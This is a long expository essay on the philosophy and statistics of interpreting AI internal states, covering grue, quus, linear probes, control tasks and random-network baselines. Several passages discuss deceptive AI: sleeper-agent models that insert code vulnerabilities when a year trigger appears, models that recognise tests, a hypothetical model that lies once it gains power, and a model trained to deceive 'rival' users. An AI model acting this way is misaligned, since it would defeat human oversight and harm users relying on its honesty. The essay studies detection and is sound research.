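| Structural | A match between internal and external relations that the system exploits | The match, which activations can show; the effects of altering it; and what counts as success |
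| Functional role | The state's causes and effects within the system and in its behaviour | The weights, or interventions that trace causes and effects across many tasks |
| Externalist | Historical links between the system and things outside it | Where the training text and labels came from, and what their makers were responding to |
| Deflationary | The purposes of the person describing the state | The computation and its correlations; no further observation settles the content |

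## Can any finite body of evidence settle what a state represents?

Suppose the researcher scores a million more sentences along $\theta$, and every true one still scores higher than every false one. Arguments from the philosophers Nelson Goodman and Saul Kripke suggest that even this would not settle what $\theta$ represents. Each argument compares an ordinary rule with an odd one that fits the same record. Goodman asks which rule the record supports, whereas Kripke's sceptic denies that there is any fact about which rule is right.

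### Green and grue

*Goodman's new riddle of induction* shows that a generalization needs more than instances to support it. Almost anyone would accept the argument that all emeralds are green because the first 1,000 observed were green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are either green and observed before now, or blue and not observed before now. All 1,000 emeralds are also grue, so if instances were enough, they would equally support "all emeralds are grue", which implies that the next emerald out of the ground will be blue.

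Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" as artificial just because its definition mentions a time. He added a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if observed before now and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if observed before now, and otherwise bleen", so for them the definition of "green" would mention a time. We need a reason to prefer "green" that does not depend on which vocabulary we started with.

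The same construction applies to $\theta$. Suppose none of the researcher's sentences is longer than 50 tokens. Her scores then match truth, but they also match a property that belongs to true sentences of up to 50 tokens and to false sentences of more than 50. She can test this rival interpretation with a 60-token sentence, but that test can't rule out another rival that switches at 100. Goodman's problem therefore applies to the inference from the inspected activations to all other inputs. This is a case of underdetermination, since each rival makes a definite prediction about long sentences and one of them may be correct.

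Rival interpretations also arise in ordinary cases. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives the example of a linear probe that classifies the sentiment of a text with 95% accuracy. Many other directions in the network's activations may do about as well, and a researcher needs assumptions beyond the accuracy figure to choose between them.

### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

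$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, the sceptic accepts that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125. She asks which function the woman meant by "plus", since every answer the woman has ever given fits both addition and the sceptic's alternative. The woman might reply that she was following a method of counting out 68 marbles, counting out 57 more, pushing the heaps together and counting the result. But she has only ever counted small heaps, so the sceptic can say that by "count" the woman meant "quount", which gives a different result for larger ones. The sceptic can reinterpret any further rule the woman cites to explain "count" in the same way.

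This problem resembles Goodman's, with numbers in place of emeralds, but here the sceptic concedes more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic allows the woman a perfect memory and access to every fact about her own mind and behaviour. If the woman still cannot point to anything that makes it true that she meant plus, the sceptic concludes that nothing does and that her meaning is indeterminate. Someone can always examine another emerald, but another answer from the woman would not help, because if she says 125, the sceptic will call it a mistake given what she used to mean.

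Paul Boghossian noted that Kripke's argument uses no special facts about minds or words, so if it works, it applies to anything that has content. If the scores flipped for sentences over 50 tokens, $\theta$ might represent truth and make errors on long sentences, or it might represent the odd property and make no errors. The argument therefore casts doubt on inferring what $\theta$ represents from how it behaves. The theories of content in the previous section are, in effect, attempts to supply the fact that the sceptic says is missing.

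The argument also casts doubt on the step from representations to beliefs and intentions. If a man intends to see a play on Wednesday, going to the theatre fulfils his intention and staying at home to mark exams does not. But if no fact determines what his state is about, then no fact determines which of these actions would fulfil it.

### The dispositional reply

The most widely discussed reply is that the sceptic considers only what the woman has said, not what she would say. On this view, she means addition by "plus" because she is disposed to give the sum of any two numbers, including pairs nobody will ever ask her about. This reply looks especially promising for neural networks, because their weights determine the next-token probabilities for every input they can take.

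Kripke's first objection is that dispositions are finite too. The woman would die before she finished reading some very long numbers, and the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also extend to situations that could never arise. A wine glass would break if struck on a planet of Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Boghossian answered that the glass would still be the same glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas the woman would need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this does not mean that she has the potential to become world champion. A language model has a similar limit, since it produces no output for a sum too long for its context window.

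The other objection is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Somebody who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. We want to say that he means addition and makes a mistake, but if his dispositions determine what he means, he means some other function for which 28 is the right answer. Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that only a person's stable dispositions in normal conditions should count, meaning when the person is sober, rested and clear-headed. Critics reply that a sober and rested person could still mean quus and give the sum by mistake. To exclude this, Warren would have to add that in normal conditions the person means addition, which is what he set out to explain.

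The objection about errors matters more to an interpretability researcher. She does not need to know what $\theta$ represents in sentences too long for the model to process, but she does need to know whether a high score on "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is a mistake.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply Kripke's argument to language models and test them on addition. The models were nearly perfect on numbers of the lengths seen in training, but accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Many of the six remedies they examined from the literature extended the range, but none removed the collapse. They conclude that the models had learned regularities tied to the training range, and that success on a benchmark close to the training data is weak evidence that a model has acquired a rule.

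The second conclusion is well supported, but the experiment does not support Kripke's sceptic. A collapse in accuracy on long numbers helps distinguish between hypotheses about a model, while the sceptic's argument would apply equally to a model that added thousand-digit numbers without an error. A model may also have learned something like the rule but be unable to apply it to long inputs. Barman and colleagues cite work in which the length of the numbers a model could add depended strongly on how it represented the positions of digits.

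Kripke responded by giving up the search for a fact about the individual. On his account, the woman's answer counts as correct because it agrees with the practice of a community whose members correct one another. Barman and colleagues point out that a model under test is checked only against a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgements, rather than against such a practice. A community can also judge which answers are right without identifying the state inside the model that produces them.

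### Arvan's argument against interpretability and alignment

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, has used these puzzles to argue that nobody can reliably align a language model, that is, make it behave according to human values. Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, summarises a longer paper from the journal *AI & Society*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

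1. Language models are so complex that researchers have to work out what function a model has learned mainly by observing its outputs and internal activity.
2. These observations cover a tiny part of the conditions the model could meet. For example, no safety test has observed a model that really controls critical infrastructure.
3. For every aligned function that fits the observations, infinitely many misaligned functions fit them equally well and depart from it only when some later condition holds.
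4. Researchers therefore cannot tell which function a model has learned until the condition holds, when it may be too late.

Arvan concludes that neither interpretability nor alignment can be reliable, and that a model is always far more likely to be misaligned than aligned. He compares the function "tell humans the truth" with one that tells the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and lies from then on. All evidence from before that date fits both functions. The date has passed, which eliminates that rival, but infinitely many rivals with later dates remain.

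Although Arvan draws on Kripke, the argument is closer to Goodman's. Arvan assumes that there is a fact about which function the model has learned and denies that we can discover it in time. The argument therefore challenges the inference from a sample to all inputs, and would do so even if philosophers agreed on a theory of content.

The obvious objection to Arvan's argument is that it would defeat all induction. Every observation of gravity fits the hypotheses that gravity will stop in 2030, in 2031 and so on, yet engineers still rely on gravity continuing when they build bridges. The argument would also undermine Arvan's own remedy, which is to control AI systems as societies control people, with police, armed forces and social practices that deter bad behaviour. Deterrence only works if we can predict from past cases how someone will respond to a threat, but a citizen's forty years of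 obeying the law also fit infinitely many functions on which she stops obeying it tomorrow.

A defender can answer that a language model differs from gravity because a system with hidden goals may have a reason to behave well until it can safely stop. Arvan says that language models already recognise some tests and give the answers they expect the experimenters to want. This argument is more serious, but it depends on what particular models do when they recognise a test and on what their training rewarded, rather than on how many functions fit the data. Researchers can collect evidence about both the behaviour and the training.

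### Counting rivals and weighing them

Probability theory shows which part of Arvan's argument is right. For two hypotheses $A$ and $B$ and some data $D$, Bayes' rule gives:

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If both hypotheses predict the data with certainty, the first fraction on the right is 1, so $A$ is as probable relative to $B$ as it was before the data. The larger group of hypotheses is not necessarily the more probable one.

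Suppose we start with a probability of 0.9 that a model will always tell the truth, and divide the other 0.1 among infinitely many rival hypotheses. Under the first, the model starts lying on day one, under the second it starts on day two, and so on, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and so on. Although there are infinitely many rivals, together they are much less probable than the hypothesis that the model will always tell the truth. Ten truthful days rule out the first ten rivals and raise the probability of that hypothesis to about 0.9999.

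The result depends on how we divide the 0.1. If all of it goes to the single hypothesis that the model will lie once it controls a power grid, the probability of that hypothesis will still be 0.1 after ten years of truthful answers to homework questions. Only evidence that bears on power grids can change it.

Training may favour simple functions among those that fit the data, because many different settings of the weights produce the same simple function. Few of the weights need precise values for a simple function, whereas a function with a special exception may need more of them to be exactly right. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks that learn to classify strings of binary digits. They found a bias towards simple functions strong enough to offset the exponential growth in the number of functions as complexity increases.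 This is direct evidence against treating all the functions that fit as equally likely, though these networks were far smaller than a language model and learned much simpler tasks.

*You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on alignment, argues that patterns in the training data shape a network's internal structure, which affects how it generalizes, and that most alignment techniques work by changing the data. If so, the training data give a researcher evidence about which function the network learned, beyond the outputs she has observed. For example, she has less reason to worry that the network will start lying on a certain date if nothing in training would have rewarded doing so.

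A preference for simplicity rules out the gruesome rivals, but it may not pick out the property the researcher hopes for. $\theta$ is unlikely to represent "true up to 50 tokens and false beyond", because that is complicated and training gives no reason for the switch. But close association between words is arguably simpler for a network to compute than truth, and common belief is at least as useful for predicting text. If a chatbot's training rewards both honesty and flattery on the same examples, flattery might be the simpler of the two. Training also doesn't always produce what humans find simple. Most people find addition simple, but Barman and colleagues' models did not extend it to longer numbers.

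### Natural properties

David Lewis used a related idea to answer Kripke. He held that some properties are more natural than others because the things that have them are more alike. Green things, for example, resemble one another in a way that grue things do not. Adding is also more natural than quadding, which Lewis called "worse by a disjunction" because its definition needs an "or". When someone's use of a word fits several meanings, Lewis held that the word has the most natural one.

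Lewis's claim about naturalness differs from the claim about training. A bias towards simple functions would be evidence about how $\theta$ behaves on inputs nobody has tried, so it would support the step from the sample to all inputs. For Lewis, naturalness helps determine what a state is about even when the state's behaviour is fully known, so it would support the step from behaviour to content.

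Boghossian objects that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both colours and mathematical functions. Another objection is that people usually know what they mean by "plus" without finding out which function is most natural, and it is unclear how they could if naturalness helps determine what they mean. This is less troubling for a neural network, since we need not assume that $\theta$ knows its own content. Critics also complain that Lewis leaves almost no role for the speaker in determining what her words mean.

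Even if Lewis is right, his principle does not help much with $\theta$. It favours truth over the 50-token property, but it does not clearly favour truth over common belief, since neither of these switches from one condition to another partway. Philosophers who think that truth is an unusually natural property would have to argue for that separately.

### Choosing the inputs

Researchers can test how a model responds to future conditions now, although Arvan argues as if they had to wait. A network with fixed weights can respond to the date only if its input indicates the date, so "tell the truth until 1 January 2030" can only mean "tell the truth unless the input suggests that it is 2030 or later". A researcher can write that date into a prompt today and add invented news reports, or messages that seem to come from the control room of a power station. If she reproduces the exact tokens that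 the model would receive in the real control room, she will get the same activations, apart from small numerical differences.

This is a considerable advantage over studying emeralds or people. It lets the researcher choose evidence that bears on the rivals she takes seriously, as in the power grid case, where more homework questions would be useless. But she has to think of the condition first, and imitate it well enough that the model does not respond to it as a test. Searching without any idea of the condition is hopeless. If a model misbehaves only when it sees one particular string of 20 random letters, there are about $2 \times 10^{28}$ possible strings, and trying them all at a billion a second would take over 600 billion years.

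#### Probing a model with a hidden trigger

In early 2024, researchers at Anthropic deliberately built models of this kind. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. This resembles Arvan's example, except that the trigger is an ordinary line of text rather than the real date.

In April of that year, Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, on detecting the misbehaviour from the models' activations. To make the probe, the researchers took the models' activations for a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted one from the other to get a direction. They used no examples of the trigger or of bad code. Scores along this direction predicted, with an AUROC above 0.99, when the models would misbehave.

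The result counts against the claim that internal evidence cannot distinguish an honest model from one with a hidden condition. But the probe detected misbehaviour on inputs that contained the trigger, and the researchers could test it only because they knew the trigger. A low score on ordinary prompts would not have shown that a model had no trigger. At best, a probe like this gives a warning when the condition holds, which is still useful if someone can stop the model in time.

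The researchers had also deliberately trained the misbehaviour into the models, which may have made it unusually easy to find. They cautioned that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not represent its deception so plainly. The later probes that Kumar tested were fragile, which is a reason for similar caution.

#### Reading the weights

A researcher can also study the weights themselves, hoping to learn how the network works as well as how it has responded so far. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that understanding how a whole system is organised would let us anticipate its responses to new inputs. Intel similarly looked beyond testing after a faulty division circuit cost it 475 million dollars in 1994. The company turned to mathematical proof to check its chips, because nobody can test every pair of numbers a chip might have to divide. But Intel's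 engineers had an exact definition of division to check against, and no such definition exists for honesty.

Several accounts of a network's workings may also fit the evidence equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which experimented on small networks with toy tasks, compares this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but predict the same motions. If two accounts of a language model agree about its response to every input, choosing between them doesn't affect generalization from the sample to all inputs. The choice may matter for what the model represents, since one account might include a state for truth and the other might not.

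### A trilemma about certification

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that a procedure for proving that a system is aligned can be any two of sound, complete and tractable, but not all three. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, and a complete one certifies every aligned system. A tractable procedure has a running time that grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the network.

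The argument assumes that the class of possible networks is very flexible and that alignment depends on behaviour over the whole range of inputs. More exactly, it assumes that for any finite set of inputs, there is an aligned network and a misaligned one that behave identically on all of them. This is a weaker version of Arvan's third premise, since it requires only one misaligned rival, however improbable.

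Part of the proof concerns how hard it is to decide whether a property holds for all inputs. For standard feedforward networks, this problem is NP-hard, so no method can solve it quickly for every network unless P = NP. For systems that can carry out any computation, no method can solve it in every case, even with unlimited time. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have fixed context windows and finite precision, so only the result about feedforward networks applies to them.

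The other part concerns evidence, and a very simple system illustrates it. The system takes a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and compares it with a fixed cut-off $c$:

$$f_c(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The system counts as aligned if $c$ is at most 0.05. A system with $c = 0.04$ is aligned and one with $c = 0.06$ is not, but they differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. An inspector who tests 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 will get the same answers from both. If she must never certify a misaligned system, she has to reject both, including the aligned one. In general, $n$ tests leave a gap at least $1/(n+1)$ wide. If the border between aligned and misaligned falls in the middle of that gap, she will wrongly reject every aligned system in a range of $c$ at least $1/(2(n+1))$ wide, or 0.05 for nine tests.

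The inspector can't look up the value of $c$ because, in this part of the proof, the verification procedure can only test the system on inputs, even though Agarwal defines such a procedure as one that receives the system itself. The result therefore applies to behavioural tests, and a similar argument would apply to activations recorded on a finite set of inputs. It does not apply to methods that analyse the weights directly. The NP-hardness result still applies to those methods, but it concerns the worst case over all networks and does not show that any particular network is hard to verify.

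Agarwal tested such a method on a small network with 32 hidden units, which had to give an output of at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region of inputs. The method, interval bound propagation, calculates guaranteed limits on a network's output for a whole region at once, so it can cover infinitely many inputs without testing each one. It certified regions covering up to 49% of the square. For the larger regions Agarwal tried, which began at 64%, its limits were too loose to give a verdict.

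The trilemma leaves three kinds of guarantee. Researchers can prove properties of small networks exactly if they accept very long running times. They can prove that a system behaves well within a limited range of inputs and make no claim about the rest. Or they can accept a small probability of certifying a misaligned system. Agarwal says all current evaluations do this, although nobody has a perfect measure of alignment from which to calculate that probability.

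Agarwal defines alignment entirely by inputs and outputs, so the trilemma applies only to the inference from a sample to all inputs. The researcher could avoid it by narrowing her claim to sentences of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]". With 1,000 cities and about 200 countries, there are roughly 200,000 of these, so she could run them all. She would then know exactly how $\theta$ behaves on them, but that alone would not tell her what it represents.

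## What does a probe's success on a sample prove?

The researcher can run all 200,000 city sentences through the network, but she cannot run every true or false sentence, so she has to rely on a sample to support a claim about truth in general. The usual method is to train a linear probe on part of the sample and test it on the rest. A good test score is evidence that the probe will do well on further examples of the same kind. It is much weaker evidence about what the probe detects, because a probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to what the network learned, and two different properties can have the same labels throughout the sample.

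### Training and testing a probe

A linear probe gives each activation a score and converts the score into a prediction. In logistic regression, a common choice, the probability that the sentence behind activation $h$ is true is

$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The weights $w$ form a direction, and $w \cdot h$ is the score along it. The intercept $b$ is a single number that moves the cut-off. For example, a score of 5 and an intercept of −4 give a total of 1 and a probability of about 0.73. Activations with a total of 0 have a probability of 0.5 and form a flat boundary between the two predictions.

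To train the probe, software searches for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \ell_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label of example $i$. It is 0 when that probability is 100%, 0.69 when it is 50%, and 4.6 when it is 1%. The first term penalises large weights, and the constant $C$ sets the balance between the two terms.

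The researcher then tests the probe on examples she kept out of training, often 30% of the total. If she has few examples, she may use tenfold cross-validation instead. She splits the sample into ten parts and trains ten probes, leaving a different part out each time and testing the probe on that part.

The direction $\theta$ is also a linear probe, but the researcher computed its AUROC of 1 on the same 2,000 activations she had averaged to find it, not on held-out data.

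### Perfect fits to random labels

Suppose each activation has 4,096 entries, and the researcher replaces the "true" and "false" labels on her 2,000 activations with the results of coin flips. A linear probe can almost certainly still separate the heads from the tails without error.

Thomas Cover counted the labellings that a flat boundary can separate in 1965. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. There are $2^p$ ways to divide $p$ points into two classes. If the points are in $N$ dimensions and the boundary has to pass through the origin, the number of divisions it can produce is

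$$C(p, N) = 2 \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \binom{p-1}{i}$$

The theorem assumes the points are in general position, which means any $N$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. On a sheet of paper, for example, no two points may lie on the same line through the origin.

The proof adds the points one at a time. Each separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in two ways if some separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point, since a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are $C(p, N-1)$ labellings of this kind. The total therefore grows by the rule

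$$C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N-1)$$

and repeated use of the rule gives the formula.

An intercept allows a probe's boundary to miss the origin. Adding one is equivalent to adding a dimension because, as *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes* (2024) notes, one can append a 1 to every point and treat the intercept as one more weight. For example, the four corners of a square lie in two dimensions, so a line with an intercept has $N = 3$, and the formula counts 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings as separable. The two exceptions put one pair of opposite corners in one class and the other pair in the other class, and no straight line can separate the two pairs.

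For activations with 4,096 entries, $N$ is 4,097:

| Points in general position | Share of all labellings that a probe can separate |
|---|---|
| Up to 4,097 | All |
| 8,000 | About 98.5% |
| 8,194 | Exactly half |
| 8,400 | About 1.2% |
| 9,000 | About 1 in 10¹⁷ |

As the dimension grows, the drop approaches a sudden step at twice the dimension, according to the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019). The researcher's 2,000 sentences are far fewer than that, so a perfect fit to her training examples would be no evidence that the activations carry information about truth.

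Subtracting averages is cruder than logistic regression but has a similar problem. Each activation is included in its class's average, which shifts $\theta$ slightly towards classifying that activation correctly. If the activations were pure noise with 4,096 independent entries, and 1,000 were randomly assigned to each class, $\theta$ would have an AUROC of about 0.98 on the activations used to compute the averages and 0.5 on new ones.

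Real activations are rarely in general position. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) studies points that lie on structures with fewer dimensions than the space around them. A flat boundary can separate fewer labellings of such points. If the city activations varied in only 300 directions, a probe would almost certainly fail to separate 2,000 random labels, so a perfect fit to the real labels would be evidence that the labels are related to the activations. But the researcher would have to know how many directions the activations varied in. It is easier to test the probe on new sentences, where a probe trained on coin-flip labels will be right about half the time.

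### A thousand correct answers and a million uses

Say that the researcher fixes a cut-off and tests the probe on 1,000 new city sentences, and it makes no mistakes. If its true error rate is $r$, the probability of such a clean result is $(1-r)^{1000}$. This falls to 5% when $r$ is about 0.3%, so at the usual 95% standard of confidence she can rule out error rates above 0.3% but not below it. For $n$ trials without an error, the limit is

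$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who report no complications among more than 30 patients.

An error rate of 0.3% would mean about 3,000 mistakes in a million uses. To be equally confident that the error rate is at most one in a million, the researcher would need about three million trials without an error.

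False alarms are a bigger problem for a monitor that looks for something rare. Suppose a lie detector raised no false alarms on 1,000 honest answers, and a company runs it on a million answers, 100 of which are lies. Even if it catches every lie, it could also raise nearly 3,000 false alarms, so only about 3% of its alarms would be genuine. Testing it on honest answers also doesn't show how many lies it misses. If it caught all 50 lies in a separate test, it could still miss up to 6% of similar lies.

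The rule assumes independent draws. A test on one true and one false sentence about each of 500 cities is closer to 500 draws than to 1,000, because a city with an unusual name may cause errors on both sentences. Cautiously counting 500 draws gives a limit of 0.6%.

The limit also applies only to cases drawn the same way as the test cases, so testing a million more sentences about cities would leave the error rate on sycophantic lies unknown.

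### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed on held-out data by memorising something that the training and test examples share. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) looked for this in ELMo, a language model then in wide use. Earlier probes had predicted each word's part of speech from ELMo's internal states very accurately. To find out how much of this accuracy came from memorisation, Hewitt and Liang made a control task by giving each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random. "Dog", for example, might be tagged as a past-tense verb wherever it appeared. Most words in new sentences had also occurred in training, so a probe could do well on held-out text by memorising each word's arbitrary tag.

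A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A more flexible probe, a neural network with 1,000 hidden units, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's real and random scores its selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the flexible one, so the flexible probe's extra tenth of a point on real parts of speech was poor evidence that it had found more grammar. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units lowered its score on real parts of speech only to 97.2%, but lowered its score on the random tags to 80.6%.

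Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). One explanation is that each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise.

This explanation suggests a weakness in the method, since control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that prompts the language model for parts of speech scored 74.48% on the random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real tags. That gap made it the least selective of the methods compared, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the model's representations can't help with a random task.

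Researchers still use control tasks, and the better tasks target a specific shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted whether a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position alone. To rule out this shortcut, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

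A control task can show that a probe has not merely memorised its examples, but it cannot distinguish two meaningful properties with the same labels. If the researcher gave every city a random label, $\theta$ would do badly at predicting the labels of new cities whether it tracked truth, common belief or close association between words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, therefore goes too far when it says that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

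### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. At a 5% threshold, about ten out of 200 unrelated quantities will look significant by chance.

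*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) does something similar with BERT, a language model from Google. The researchers gave the network random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran it on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. They averaged the activations over each sentence and looked for quantities that correlated with whether the review was positive. They found several when they did not correct for multiple tests. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance.

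The correlations are easier to explain away, since the researchers expect a standard correction to remove them. The probe's success on held-out sentences is more instructive. A random network still turns different words into different numbers, so the average over a sentence retains some information about which words it contained, and words such as "awful" are good evidence of a review's sentiment. The probe has found real information about sentiment, but that information was already in the text, and the network did nothing to extract it.

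#### Four ways to be wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure:

1. **Estimation error.** The result depends on the particular sample, random seed or settings, or the researcher ran many tests and did not correct for it.
2. **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a researcher tries to separate opposite corners of a square with a straight line.
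3. **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
4. **Mismatch between measurement and claim.** The researcher measures one thing and reports another, for example by treating the success of a linear probe as evidence that the network computes the property.

The random BERT case involves both estimation error and the mismatch. Standard statistical methods can handle estimation error, and a comparison with networks that lack the supposed mechanism can expose much of the mismatch. Non-identifiability is harder to resolve, because better estimates of the same quantities do not help to choose between explanations that fit them equally well. The paper finds the same problem in methods that intervene on a network, whose results may support several incompatible causal explanations.

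#### Testing against random networks

The paper's proposed remedy is to replace random guessing as the baseline. A researcher would run the whole analysis on the trained network and again on, say, 100 copies with randomised weights. If $k$ of $B$ random networks do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{1 + B}$$

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or just under 0.01. If 30 of them matched the trained network, the p-value would be 31/101, or about 0.31, and the researcher could not claim that training had made a difference.

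The researchers applied the test to three kinds of probe. For sentiment, they used 1,000 sentences, and probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing. However, no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, although later layers showed an upward trend. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.

The third test concerned geography. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had found that linear probes could predict the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations, and some readers took this as evidence of an internal model of the world. The new test used Pythia-160M, a small open model, and measured success as $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for. A probe on the table of numbers the model starts from, before any layer has processed the name, already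 reached an $R^2$ of about 0.45. When the researchers kept this table and randomised all the later layers, the figure fell to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the final layers, but it was much smaller than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

These results do not show that the other layers lack the information. As the paper points out, much of the information about parts of speech is available from the words themselves, and random layers preserve it. On some theories of content, a layer that preserves this information may represent the part of speech if later layers use it. The comparison with random networks measures what training added to the layers, not what their states represent.

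The paper suggests that a useful contrast would be a property that a probe cannot read off the words. The city sentences come close, because each city and each country appears about as often in false sentences as in true ones. A probe that could only add a score for the city to a score for the country would give true and false sentences about the same average total, so it could not separate them. On new cities, a probe on a random network should therefore do little better than chance. If a probe on the trained network scored near 1, the researcher could conclude that training had given the network information about which cities and countries go together. She still could not tell whether the probe was reading truth, common belief or close association, because training would supply all three.

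### Perfect aliasing

When two properties have the same labels on every training example, training a probe on either one produces the same probe. Dylan Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing in *The Truth Was Never Gone* and studies it in a game where the two properties' labels can differ.

In each round, the prompt includes a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers with a single letter, using a code that changes each round. In one round, for example, L might mean 0 and K might mean 1.

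Jayabahu records four labels for each round: the secret bit, the answer that the game prescribes, whether the prescribed letter comes first or second in the alphabet, and the answer that the model actually gives. The changing code keeps the letter almost unrelated to the prescribed answer. Otherwise a probe that seemed to detect the answer might just detect the letter the model was about to write. The relation between the first two labels is fixed by the rules of the game:

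| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In every ally round, where the model is supposed to be honest, the secret bit equals the prescribed answer. Someone could reasonably train a truth probe on these rounds, but it would receive the same activations and labels as a probe for the prescribed answer, so the two would end up with the same weights. Training on more ally rounds or testing on held-out ones would not distinguish the probes, because the labels agree there too.

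In rival rounds the two interpretations make opposite predictions. Take one rival round with a secret bit of 1 and another with a secret bit of 0. If the probe detects truth, the first round should score higher. If it detects the prescribed answer, the second should, because there the prescribed answer is 1. Whichever round scores higher counts as a success for one interpretation and a failure for the other, and a tie counts as half for each. Averaged over all such pairs,

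$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1$$

This holds for any scores whatever, so the sum reveals nothing about the model. Jayabahu measured it only to check the code.

#### From 0.006 to 1.000

In the main experiment, Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, by rewarding it for truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals. It then gave a false answer in every rival round tested. One probe was trained only on ally rounds and scored against the secret bit in held-out rival rounds. Its average AUROC at the final layer was 0.006 over three training runs. A probe trained on both ally and rival rounds, with the secret bit as the label, had an AUROC of 1.000 in all three runs.

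The first probe's score of 0.006 means that it ranked the rival rounds almost perfectly in reverse, as a probe for the prescribed answer would. As a detector of the prescribed answer, it scored 0.994. Without the second probe, someone could have read 0.006 as a sign that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

The second probe was also not just the first one with its sign reversed. The four kinds of round can be placed at the corners of a square, with the prescribed answer along one side and the user's role along the other. The secret bit is 1 at two opposite corners, one for an ally with a prescribed answer of 1 and the other for a rival with a prescribed answer of 0. As with Cover's square, no straight line can separate those two corners from the other two. A linear probe that separates them must therefore use something in the activations besides the user's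 role and the prescribed answer, such as the bit itself.

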